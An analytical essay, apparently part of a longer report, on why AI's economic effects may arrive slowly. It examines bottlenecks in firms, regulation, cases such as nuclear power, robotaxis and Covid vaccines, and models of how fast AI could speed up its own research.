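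More releases need not mean that people use more software. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps on four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four. A growing share of new apps have almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit. In McKinsey's survey, nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had built software with AI instead of buying it.

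### How the queue moves

In both studies, AI speeds up an early step and work then piles up at a later one. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers can check 12. If AI doubles the writing to 20, only 12 get through. Output rises by 20%, and the queue grows by eight changes every week. The team can add reviewers, check less carefully or let AI do the checking, but the queue may then move to testing or to the meeting where managers decide what to build.

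Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one step and the human effort needed at the next. That is even lower than the 0.3 Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. If AI's output and human effort count equally at every step, this elasticity gives

1/Y³ = ½(1/H³) + ½(1/M³)

where Y is the output of a step, H is human effort there and M is what arrives from the step before, all starting at 1. Unlimited AI-written code makes the last term zero, so with the same human effort the next step produces 1.26 times as much. Using 1.26 as M for the step after that gives 1.10, and one more step gives 1.05. An enormous gain in writing code thus ends up as 5% more output three steps later.

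The calculation holds human effort fixed and leaves every later step to people, so it describes a firm that hasn't reorganised. But the company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its code review to AI within months of setting its target. If AI could reliably take over the later steps one at a time, output would jump each time the firm cleared a queue. How long this takes depends on how quickly managers come to trust AI with work they used to check themselves.

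The two studies differ on why the gains grow over time. In He and colleagues' data, developers gained more as they used AI more, which suggests that people and firms have to learn. But models also improved during those months, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. Demirer and colleagues found that the output of people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks levelled off for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. Developers who had adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model didn't change, showed no such rise. The gains will follow AI's abilities fairly closely if better models are the main cause, but they will come later if the main cause is practice, however good the models get.

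### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon has been reorganising around robots for longer than most firms have used modern AI. In 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, whose wheeled robots carry shelves to workers so that the workers don't have to walk to them. Amazon had about 15,000 of these robots at the end of 2014. In mid-2025 it announced that it had more than a million robots of all kinds at over 300 sites. The fleet therefore doubled about every 21 months. Amazon had plenty of money and its own robot factory, and it didn't need to persuade anyone else to take part.

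Amazon introduced the robots mainly in new warehouses, because they need flat floors with printed markers and fenced areas that people normally stay out of. Factory owners had similarly got the most from electric motors in new factories. People still took the items off the shelves, because robots couldn't reliably grasp millions of different products, and this became the slowest step. The investigative outlet Reveal reported in 2020 that pickers who used to handle about 100 items an hour were expected to handle up to 400 in robotic warehouses, and that these warehouses had higher rates of serious injury.

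Amazon's workforce grew from 88,000 people in 2012 to about 1.6 million in 2021, mostly because the company was selling and delivering so much more. Between 2021 and 2024 it shrank slightly while sales rose by more than a third. Some of those sales come from cloud computing, so this isn't a clean measure of what robots did. A better one may be Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, which opened in 2024 with robots for storing, sorting and moving goods. Internal documents obtained by the New York Times put its staff at about a quarter less than it would have needed without the automation. The company planned to copy the design at around 40 sites by the end of 2027. (Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans.)

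Amazon took 12 years from buying the robot maker to having a building that needed a quarter fewer people. Much of that delay came from inventing robots that could handle individual items, rather than from reorganising. If Amazon copies the design to 40 sites in about three years, reorganising will have taken less time than developing the technology.

### Diffusion at the pace of people

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most firms to reorganise slowly even when the technology works. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people and organisations have to change before a technology brings benefits, and that faster progress in AI doesn't make them change faster. Firms learn what a system is good for mainly by using it on real work, and where mistakes could do serious harm, they can extend its use only gradually. One of their examples is a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis,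 a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it at a Michigan hospital. A hospital with this experience has good reason to test the next tool for longer.

They also warn against judging a model's usefulness by its test scores. Passing a bar exam is little evidence that a model can do a lawyer's job, because most of that job is unlike answering exam questions.

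The evidence from firms fits Narayanan and Kapoor's description of how AI spreads better than it fits their timescale. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the order to use AI changed little by itself, and most of the gain came with months of use. But this took less than a year, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades. For those effects to take that long, most firms would have to be far slower than this one or repeat the process many times. Both are plausible in hospitals and banks, but less so in software.

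A common reply is that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI two years after it reached the mass market. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and personal computers 20% after three. Programmers have moved faster still. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that 16 to 23% of about 129,000 GitHub projects were using coding agents within months of the tools becoming available.

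These comparisons are mostly about access and use. A family in 1984 had to buy a computer for thousands of dollars, while most people who try a chatbot already own the phone it runs on. Bick and colleagues also found that use at work had spread only about as fast as the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor add that someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. Fast early use does remove one cause of delay, because a firm that decides to redesign its work will already have staff who know the tools.

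### AI that joins a firm like a new employee

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI will become a "drop-in remote worker" that firms can take on like a new employee, without redesigning themselves. It would read the documents, ask colleagues questions and fit into the existing procedures. He thinks this could happen before firms have finished the tedious work of fitting today's weaker systems into their operations, so the economic effect would arrive quite suddenly. If he is right, the slow redesign that surveys now record is weak evidence of how fast firms will change later.

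AI employees would also be easier to train than human ones. A firm has to train each new person separately, but once one copy of an AI has learned how the firm handles its accounts, the other copies could have the same knowledge immediately.

Still, hiring is easy partly because firms do it a few people at a time. A company that took on a thousand excellent programmers in one week would have the same trouble as the one in He and colleagues' study, since someone would have to decide what they should build and check their work. AI managers and reviewers could do much of this too, but only if the owners were willing to put them in charge. Employers also have references, contracts and courts to help them deal with serious mistakes and theft by staff, and they would have to work out substitutes for these when using AI. Being able to take on AI like new staff would therefore remove much of the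 delay in redesigning tasks, but less of the delay in handing over authority.

### New firms that replace old ones

Production may reorganise around AI without old firms changing, if new firms can take their customers. A company founded around AI has no old procedures to redesign and no staff to retrain. One study found a similar pattern inside a single company. AI raised output by about 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older projects, and the 12% effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

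The record of American business suggests that new firms normally replace old ones slowly. In the Census Bureau's statistics, new firms made up about one in eight employers in the early 1980s and about one in 12 in the 2010s. Each year's new firms account for roughly 2% of private employment, and about half of new businesses close within five years. Firms less than about ten years old employ only around a fifth of workers. Newcomers had a large advantage in online shopping, but 30 years after Amazon sold its first book in 1995, online sales, including those of old chains such as Walmart, were only about 16% of American retail.

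How long replacement takes depends mostly on how fast the new firms can grow. Suppose they begin with 2% of an industry's sales. If their sales grow by 20% a year relative to those of the old firms, they need 21 years to reach half the market. At 50% a year they need almost ten years, and at 100% less than six. In the past, few firms could double their sales for several years running, because they had to find and train so many people. AI workers would remove that limit, and software firms could then grow extremely fast, but a new manufacturer would still have to wait for its factory to be built.

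Winning customers may be the harder problem. App marketplaces show that producing more helps little if nobody notices the product, and people change their bank or doctor much less readily than they try an app.

Replacement can also happen without new firms. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found in a 2006 study that nearly all the growth in American retail productivity over the decade to 1997 came from more productive shops opening and less productive ones closing. But many of the more productive shops belonged to large national chains, which already had the money and the suppliers. Something similar could happen with AI. It might help small firms overtake large ones, but for now the large firms are mostly ahead in using it. In the Census data, firms with at least 250 employees are nearly twice as likely to use AI as those with five to nine, and in McKinsey's survey only the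 large organisations increased their use of agents over the past year. Yotzov and colleagues do, however, find more use among younger firms.

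## How long can laws and politics delay the change?

A new firm can take an old one's customers only if the law lets it operate. Rules, and the politics behind them, have held back some technologies for decades. American nuclear reactors took four or five years to build in the 1960s and more than twelve by the late 1970s. But governments can move fast when they want something badly enough. In 2020 they authorised vaccines against a new disease in under a year, instead of the usual ten or so.

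### How rules slow production

Permits delay the start of construction, and licences restrict who may do the work. Even where no law forbids an AI system, a hospital's insurer may refuse to cover it if it is unclear who would be liable when it injures a patient. Unions can also keep a technology out by contract. The agreement for dockers on the American east coast bars fully automated terminals until it expires in September 2030. Public buyers are slow because they have to budget in advance. A Pentagon programme normally has to request money about two years before it can spend it, and the best AI models are out of date much sooner than that.

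Many rules also require a person to take responsibility for a decision. Suppose a doctor needs 15 minutes to assess a scan alone and three minutes to check an AI's assessment. Each doctor can then handle at most five times as many scans, however fast the AI is. Unlike a permit delay, which eventually ends, this limit lasts as long as the rule is in force.

Rules slow growth the most when they change halfway through a project. A company that waits a year for a permit before buying anything can use its money elsewhere, while one that has to stop building has steel and concrete tied up in an unfinished project. In the earlier example of construction lags, lengthening the lag from one year to two would raise the economy's doubling time from 17 months to 22.

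### Nuclear power in the United States

*Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) compares build times and costs across countries. The costs are in 2010 dollars per kilowatt of capacity and exclude interest.

| Reactors | Build time | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| US, completed in the 1960s | 40–60 months | about $1,000 |
| US, late 1970s and after | 150–200 months | up to nearly $11,000 |
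| France, standard series of the late 1970s and early 1980s | 65–90 months | rose only modestly |
| South Korea, begun 2008–2013 | 72–79 months | $1,762–2,061 |
| US, Vogtle 3 and 4 | 10 years for Vogtle 3 | $7,730 |

Pielke mainly blames rules that changed during construction. Federal regulators had 21 guides on acceptable design and building practice in 1971 and 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply. A 1971 court ruling affected 88 reactors that were already seeking permits, under construction or awaiting a licence. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Plants under construction at the time typically cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

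Regulation was probably not the only cause of rising nuclear construction costs. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that engineering, supervision and other indirect costs made up 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. For the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor, it attributes about 30% of the cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff interrupting the work. Some of the rest was due to bad management. Workers were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked materials or tools, or because crews got in one another's way. The 30% may understate regulation's effect, since new rules also led to redesigns and damaged morale, which the paper counts separately.

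The cost data are also in dispute. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the study behind most of these figures leaves out interest and ignores problems with the French data. If a builder spends evenly and pays 8% a year, interest adds about 23% to the cost of a five-year project and 84% to that of a 14-year one. The American figures therefore understate what the delays cost.

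According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, no company began building a reactor in the United States between the accident and 2009. By then the industry had lost much of its skill. Pielke cites a government report that blames the overruns at Vogtle on faulty components, late deliveries, poor preparation and a workforce with no recent experience. The Institute for Progress reports that the owners of two more reactors, in South Carolina, cancelled them after the estimated cost rose from $9.8 billion to $25 billion. A long legal delay can therefore weaken an industry's ability to build, and relaxing the rules won't quickly restore it.

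### Driverless taxis

In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, now the largest American robotaxi company. Nevada licensed it to test on public roads in 2012, and California began issuing test permits in 2014, at first only for cars with a person at the wheel.

Arizona is the best evidence of how much of the wait was due to law. From 2015 the state allowed testing with hardly any special rules, but Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the general public there until October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. So the technology probably accounts for most of the first 11 years. California let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, almost three years after the Phoenix launch. Law explains at most those three years, and probably less, because San Francisco is harder to drive in.

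Waymo operates in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles* cites the company's figure of more than 500,000 paid rides a week. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026 and were adding about 50 million a quarter. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 16,000. Even if its mileage doubled every year, it would need more than seven years to reach 1% of the total. In the cities that already allow the service, Waymo's growth depends mostly on how fast it can add cars, map streets and find places to charge them.

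Law still restricts robotaxis in some places. Waymo can't pick up passengers at Los Angeles airport. Officials there have said they will allow it once a long-delayed train opens, in February at the earliest. In San Diego, some local officials want more say over where the cars may go. New York City's first permit, in August 2025, required a trained person behind the wheel.

One accident can also reverse years of regulatory approvals. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits within about three weeks, accusing the company of withholding information, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. If Waymo's own safety figures are right, delaying robotaxis also means more crashes with injuries. El Español reports Waymo's rate as 0.67 such crashes per million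 miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on the same streets.

### Covid vaccines

Before 2020 the fastest vaccine on record, for mumps, had taken about four years. Moderna's Covid vaccine took 343 days from the publication of the virus's genome on 10 January 2020 to American authorisation on 18 December.

| Step | Rough usual time | Moderna in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Design, laboratory and animal tests | several years | 9 weeks to the first human dose |
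| Phase 1 trial, for safety and dose | 1–2 years | 11 weeks before phase 2 began |
| Phase 2 trial, on hundreds of people | about 2 years | 8 weeks before phase 3 began |
| Phase 3 trial, on 30,000 people | 2–4 years | 18 weeks to the application |
| Regulator's review | about a year | 18 days |

Moderna saved most of this time by overlapping the steps. It started each trial before the previous one had finished, and ran some animal tests alongside the first human trial. It also manufactured doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Companies normally avoid this, because if phase 2 fails, everything already spent on phase 3 and the factory is wasted. The US government took over much of that risk. In August 2020, months before the results, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 100 million doses, and it had already shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits.

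Money couldn't shorten every step. The phase 3 trial had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the virus, which happened quickly only because it was spreading widely. The regulator also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. Development also built on years of earlier research into coronaviruses and this type of vaccine. After the vaccines were approved, the obstacle was handing them out. About 2.8 million Americans had received a first dose by the end of 2020, compared with the 20 million the government had hoped for.

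Governments can relax construction rules just as fast. Germany had discussed importing liquefied gas by sea since the 1970s without building a terminal. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, parliament let developers skip the usual environmental assessment, and the first floating terminal opened that December.

Nearly everyone wanted these emergencies to end, and few people lost their jobs because of the solutions. AI that replaces workers would meet more resistance. A war, or the fear of losing one, might overcome that resistance, as war did when the US government stopped car production in 1942. High profits alone would be less persuasive to people who didn't share in them.

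### Decisions made in 2026

In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered a halt to new grid connections for data centres until the grid operator, ERCOT, had audited them. Connection requests totalled an estimated 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid had ever met. But ERCOT could stop only sites asking for at least 75 megawatts, and sites with their own power plants were exempt (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers*). On 21 September Abbott closed much of this gap by halting environmental permits for data centres as well. That order had no fixed end date (National Law Review, 2026, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*).

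Texas regulators resumed issuing environmental permits for data centers in mid-November, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that an early one went to a $24 billion SpaceX project. Approvals may stop again after Gina Hinojosa takes office in January. She defeated Governor Abbott on 3 November and promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passes new laws. ERCOT is due to present its full findings on 10 December, and the future of large grid connections may depend on them.

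A pause of a few months hardly matters to a developer who has to wait four years for a turbine anyway, as long as the order goes ahead. A moratorium that lasted through a long legislative fight would matter more, especially if other places followed. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, also voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

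California's new limit on dismissal by AI will probably slow firms much less. From July 2027, employers may not rely on software alone to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely mainly on software, a person must confirm the decision using other evidence or the underlying information. Employers dismiss people rarely enough that checking each case takes little time. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that the governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025, which also covered hiring, promotion and the assignment of work. A companion law requires firms to say when automation is the main cause of a mass layoff, but doesn't prevent the layoff. Unions sponsored both laws and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

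Another Californian law could affect output more. It bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, as PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports. Medical staff make such judgments all day, so the ceiling in the scan example would apply to much of their work.

The European Union, by contrast, has postponed many of its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Its AI Act requires safeguards such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for these systems. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027, and postponed those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards that firms needed in order to comply weren't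 ready. The postponement gives firms more time to introduce AI without these duties, though a cautious hospital may still wait for the final standards.

### Would production move elsewhere?

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but thinks stopping it would be very hard. If one American state bans the robots, investors can build in the next one, which collects the profits. If the United States holds back and China doesn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. At one doubling a year, a country that started two years before an equal rival would have an industrial base four times as large. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots.

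Erdil and Besiroglu support this view with a case from the Industrial Revolution. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but from the 1780s to the 1840s workers left anyway and people smuggled out machines and blueprints. Parliament eventually gave up the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, though they acknowledge that few past technologies offered gains on this scale.

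Nuclear power is a harder case for the argument. The United States stopped starting reactors after 1979, but Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* stresses that the rest of the world kept starting them. Pielke's figures show China's nuclear output growing by almost 800% in two decades, to 62% of the American level. But American industry didn't move abroad to use the cheap reactors, because it could burn coal and gas at home. Few countries expanded nuclear power fast enough to put pressure on the others, and its share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%. Countries with restrictive rules could keep them for decades because they lost so little by doing so.

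Full automation would offer much more, so Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI with nuclear weapons, where the fear of falling behind a rival is strong, and expect attempts to control it to be similarly imperfect. In Forethought's podcast on the physical economy, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage, even if they reached AGI later. Such a state could presumably override local objections to mines and power stations more easily, but it could also put a lot of resources into the wrong ones.

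The argument also depends on whether something can be produced far from its customers. A robot maker can move from California to Texas and sell to the same customers, but a taxi company in Phoenix can't carry passengers in New York. Hospitals, schools and building sites also have to be near the people they serve. In those industries a permissive state can influence other states only by example, so restrictive laws could last much longer. Those laws would hold down measured growth through Baumol's cost disease, but they wouldn't prevent factories elsewhere from making more factories.

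A country that welcomes the robots also needs chips and the machines that make chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced type to China, and the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022. Smugglers have got some chips into China, and Chinese firms are building their own, but a small country would find it far harder to do without imports.

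Such controls delay automation, and tighter controls delay it for longer. Suppose a country can obtain only a tenth of the automated equipment its rivals start with. If its equipment then doubles every 14 months, it needs about four years to reach its rivals' starting level. If it can obtain only a thousandth, it needs almost 12 years. It would need longer if it couldn't make its own chips, because each new generation of robots would require more imports.

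### When restraint could hold

Countries have sometimes agreed to hold back and mostly kept to the agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its members restricted trade in them with countries outside the treaty. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, partly because substitutes were fairly cheap. Nuclear weapons were much more tempting. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. That is a fairly good record, but nine exceptions would be far too many for a ban on industrial expansion, since one large country could start an industrial explosion alone.

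An agreement would have the best chance while only a few countries could make the necessary chips and all of them feared the consequences of going ahead. The United States and China would both have to take part, and each would need a way to check on the other. Members could cut off supplies to a country that broke the rules, but this threat would weaken once that country could make its own chips and machine tools.

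Better algorithms would also make AI harder to restrict. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from image-recognition research that the computing needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, a legal limit on the computing used to train AI would have to become 13 to 100 times as strict over five years to keep the same systems out of reach. Inspectors could more easily enforce a limit on factories. A country that doubled its steelworks, mines and power stations every year couldn't hide them from satellites, even if it had secretly trained the AI that ran them.

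## Does a slow economy slow the progress of AI itself?

A company can improve an AI model by finding algorithms that get more work out of the chips it already has. If AI does this research, each improvement gives the company more or better AI researchers for the next one. This software feedback loop could run while factories, firms and laws hardly changed, so a slow impact takeoff doesn't rule out a fast capabilities takeoff. But the loop would fade if new ideas became too hard to find, or if research ran short of something that only a growing economy can supply.

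### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three ways in which AI could speed up its own improvement.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Physical inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, training methods and data | About three months to train a new leading model | Almost none, as it uses existing chips |
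| Chip design | Research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt plants and make the new chips | Some, though it uses existing plants |
| Chip production | Building and running chip plants, including the mining | Years to build a plant | Most of the delay |

A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but the first few chips make little difference. Nvidia's sales of AI chips have doubled about once a year, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that manufacturers would need about a year to make as many new chips as they have already made.

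They expect AI to take over software research first, then chip design, then chip production. AI companies can observe their own programmers and generate their own training data, whereas much of the knowledge in chip research passes from one specialist to another. Chip production also needs advanced robots. A chip plant takes two to three years to build, so the software loop could repeat many times before a plant ordered on the first day opened.

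Software may have a lot of room to improve. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could eventually make existing chips ten trillion times as effective, and that better chip designs could add a further factor of a million. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effectiveness has improved language models about as much as the step from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, software alone could provide about four more such steps. These estimates of the physical limits are speculative, but software could fall far short of them and still produce a rapid takeoff in capabilities.

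### When the software loop speeds up

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the equation that most recent models start from. Economists first used it for research in general:

Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work one chip can do, and Ȧ is how fast it is rising. L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive that labour is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above zero, and a larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly.

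If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips C, then research labour is CA. Substituting this for L and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

Ȧ/A = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the AI research labour that the same chips supply, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

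Suppose the first doubling takes six months and researchers don't duplicate one another's work, so that λ is 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | about 9,000 years |
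| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 12 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 20 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 15 months |

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence is consistent with every row of the table. Estimates for particular fields also vary, for example 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. All these estimates come from periods when people did the research and the supply of chips was growing, so they may not hold for AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips.

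Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself. Their estimates are about 65% for chip design alone, 80% for chip production alone and 90% for all three together, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war. Chip production is the most likely to accelerate because doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, even without new ideas, but it also has the longest delays.

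The number of chips affects how fast the software loop runs, but not whether r is above 1. If a slow economy had supplied half as many chips, every duration in the table would double, but whether the loop accelerates or fades would not change.

### Efficiency and capability

The equation assumes that enough poor researchers can replace a good one. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that cannot easily replace one another, as in weak-link models in economics.

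The software loop then needs progress in both efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much work a chip does on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people hold research back. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips must cover all of them, so the total supply of AI labour stays the same.

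Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of progress, using continuous yearly growth rates:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = decline of the human share / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

The returns for efficiency and capability both have to be above 1. For efficiency, they are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For capability, they are about 3.5, based on a human share of research tasks that declines at a rate of about 1.16 a year and an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.61.

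The capability estimate uses the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this with the lengths of METR's test tasks to calculate that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. He attributes slightly under half of the growth in time horizons to better software rather than more computing. The 60% figure looks optimistic because it comes from 96 tasks that METR chose for testing, and deciding what to research next may be harder to automate than a test task of the same length.

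To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with values chosen at random from set ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges are partly a matter of judgement. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the runs, and estimates of how fast it is improving differ by a factor of ten.

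### Computing for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing that researchers need to test ideas, which he acknowledges may be one of the biggest obstacles. In 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went into the final training of its models, according to an estimate that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Most of the rest went into experiments.

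If a laboratory had unlimited AI researchers but no more chips, they would soon be waiting for their turn to run experiments. Suppose research labour L and experimental computing E count equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Research output R then follows

1/R = ½(1/L) + ½(1/E)

With unlimited labour and the same computing, R only doubles. If labour could easily replace experiments, there would be no such limit. Researchers have used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing to estimate which case is closer to the truth, but their results are inconclusive.

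Better software could relax this limit. A training method that needs half as much computing lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments on models of a given quality. This helps less if the important discoveries have to be tested on the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones, so some past progress may have depended on ever larger training runs.

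Tadepalli's result also changes if research effort includes experimental computing as well as staff. His figure for the growth of research effort, 0.86, covers only staff. Cunningham and colleagues include both and assume that total effort triples each year, a continuous growth rate of 1.10. Dividing Tadepalli's 0.92 by 1.10 gives efficiency returns of 0.84, so the software loop fades instead of accelerating. Both figures for research effort are reasonable estimates from weak data.

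### Why output depends more on machines than research does

Davidson's model of takeoff speeds includes limits of this kind, which he called a "wild guess", and they are much tighter for the economy than for research. With unlimited AGI and no additional machines or buildings, economic output in the model rises about sixfold (he gives about fourfold elsewhere), while research on computer hardware speeds up about a hundredfold.

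He reasoned that billions of brilliant minds, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could do an enormous amount of research, but with today's technology and equipment they could not increase the supply of goods and services nearly as much. Research produces information, and a better chip design takes no more material to write down than a worse one, whereas a second house takes as many bricks as the first. For software research, Davidson treated computing power for experiments as the equivalent of machines, so a shortage of chips can slow the research but slow construction can't, at least directly.

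The difference matters because, in the model, AI speeds up its own development well before it can do everything. With Davidson's best guesses, the capabilities takeoff, from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, takes about five years, compared with about 12 if AI never helps with research or production. When he let the assumptions vary, the median was 2.9 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a technical account of the same model, gives 3.6.

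These results leave out delays between developing an AI system and putting it to use. This probably matters less for AI research than for the rest of the economy, because an AI laboratory can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model is ready. Davidson expected AI to far surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks within a year of AGI, because AGI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

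### The time each improvement takes

A laboratory has to wait for a new model to finish training before using it, however many AI researchers it has. Ord calls the time needed for one pass through a feedback loop the generation time. His examples range from seconds for changing the software around a model, to months for training a model, to decades for inventing a new way to print chips.

The usual equation leaves out the generation time, which limits how fast efficiency can grow. When r is above 1, the equation implies that efficiency becomes infinite at a definite date, because the doublings keep getting shorter. Ord proves that this can't happen if every round takes at least some fixed time. In an old illustration by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one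 after that takes six months, and computers become infinitely fast after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, computers are instead 16 times as fast after three years and nine months, and their speed then multiplies by 16 every year.

A minimum generation time rules out infinite progress in a finite time, but it still allows progress that most people would call explosive. Ord thinks the growth rate might rise as AI takes over from human researchers, settle at a much higher level, and fall again as software approaches its limits.

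AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose a training run has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI makes one of them ever more efficient. The whole run can't become more than twice as efficient unless the other stage improves too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts. AI would quickly exhaust the improvements that are easy to test, and progress would then slow until AI could help with the rest.

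### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of this, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, 2026). According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its own research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had taken it over. The study found that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

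Overall AI progress has shown no lasting increase of that size. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into one Capabilities Index, and in September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. Between OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose by about 16 points a year. That is slightly faster but far from twice as fast, even though laboratories were also adding staff and chips quickly.

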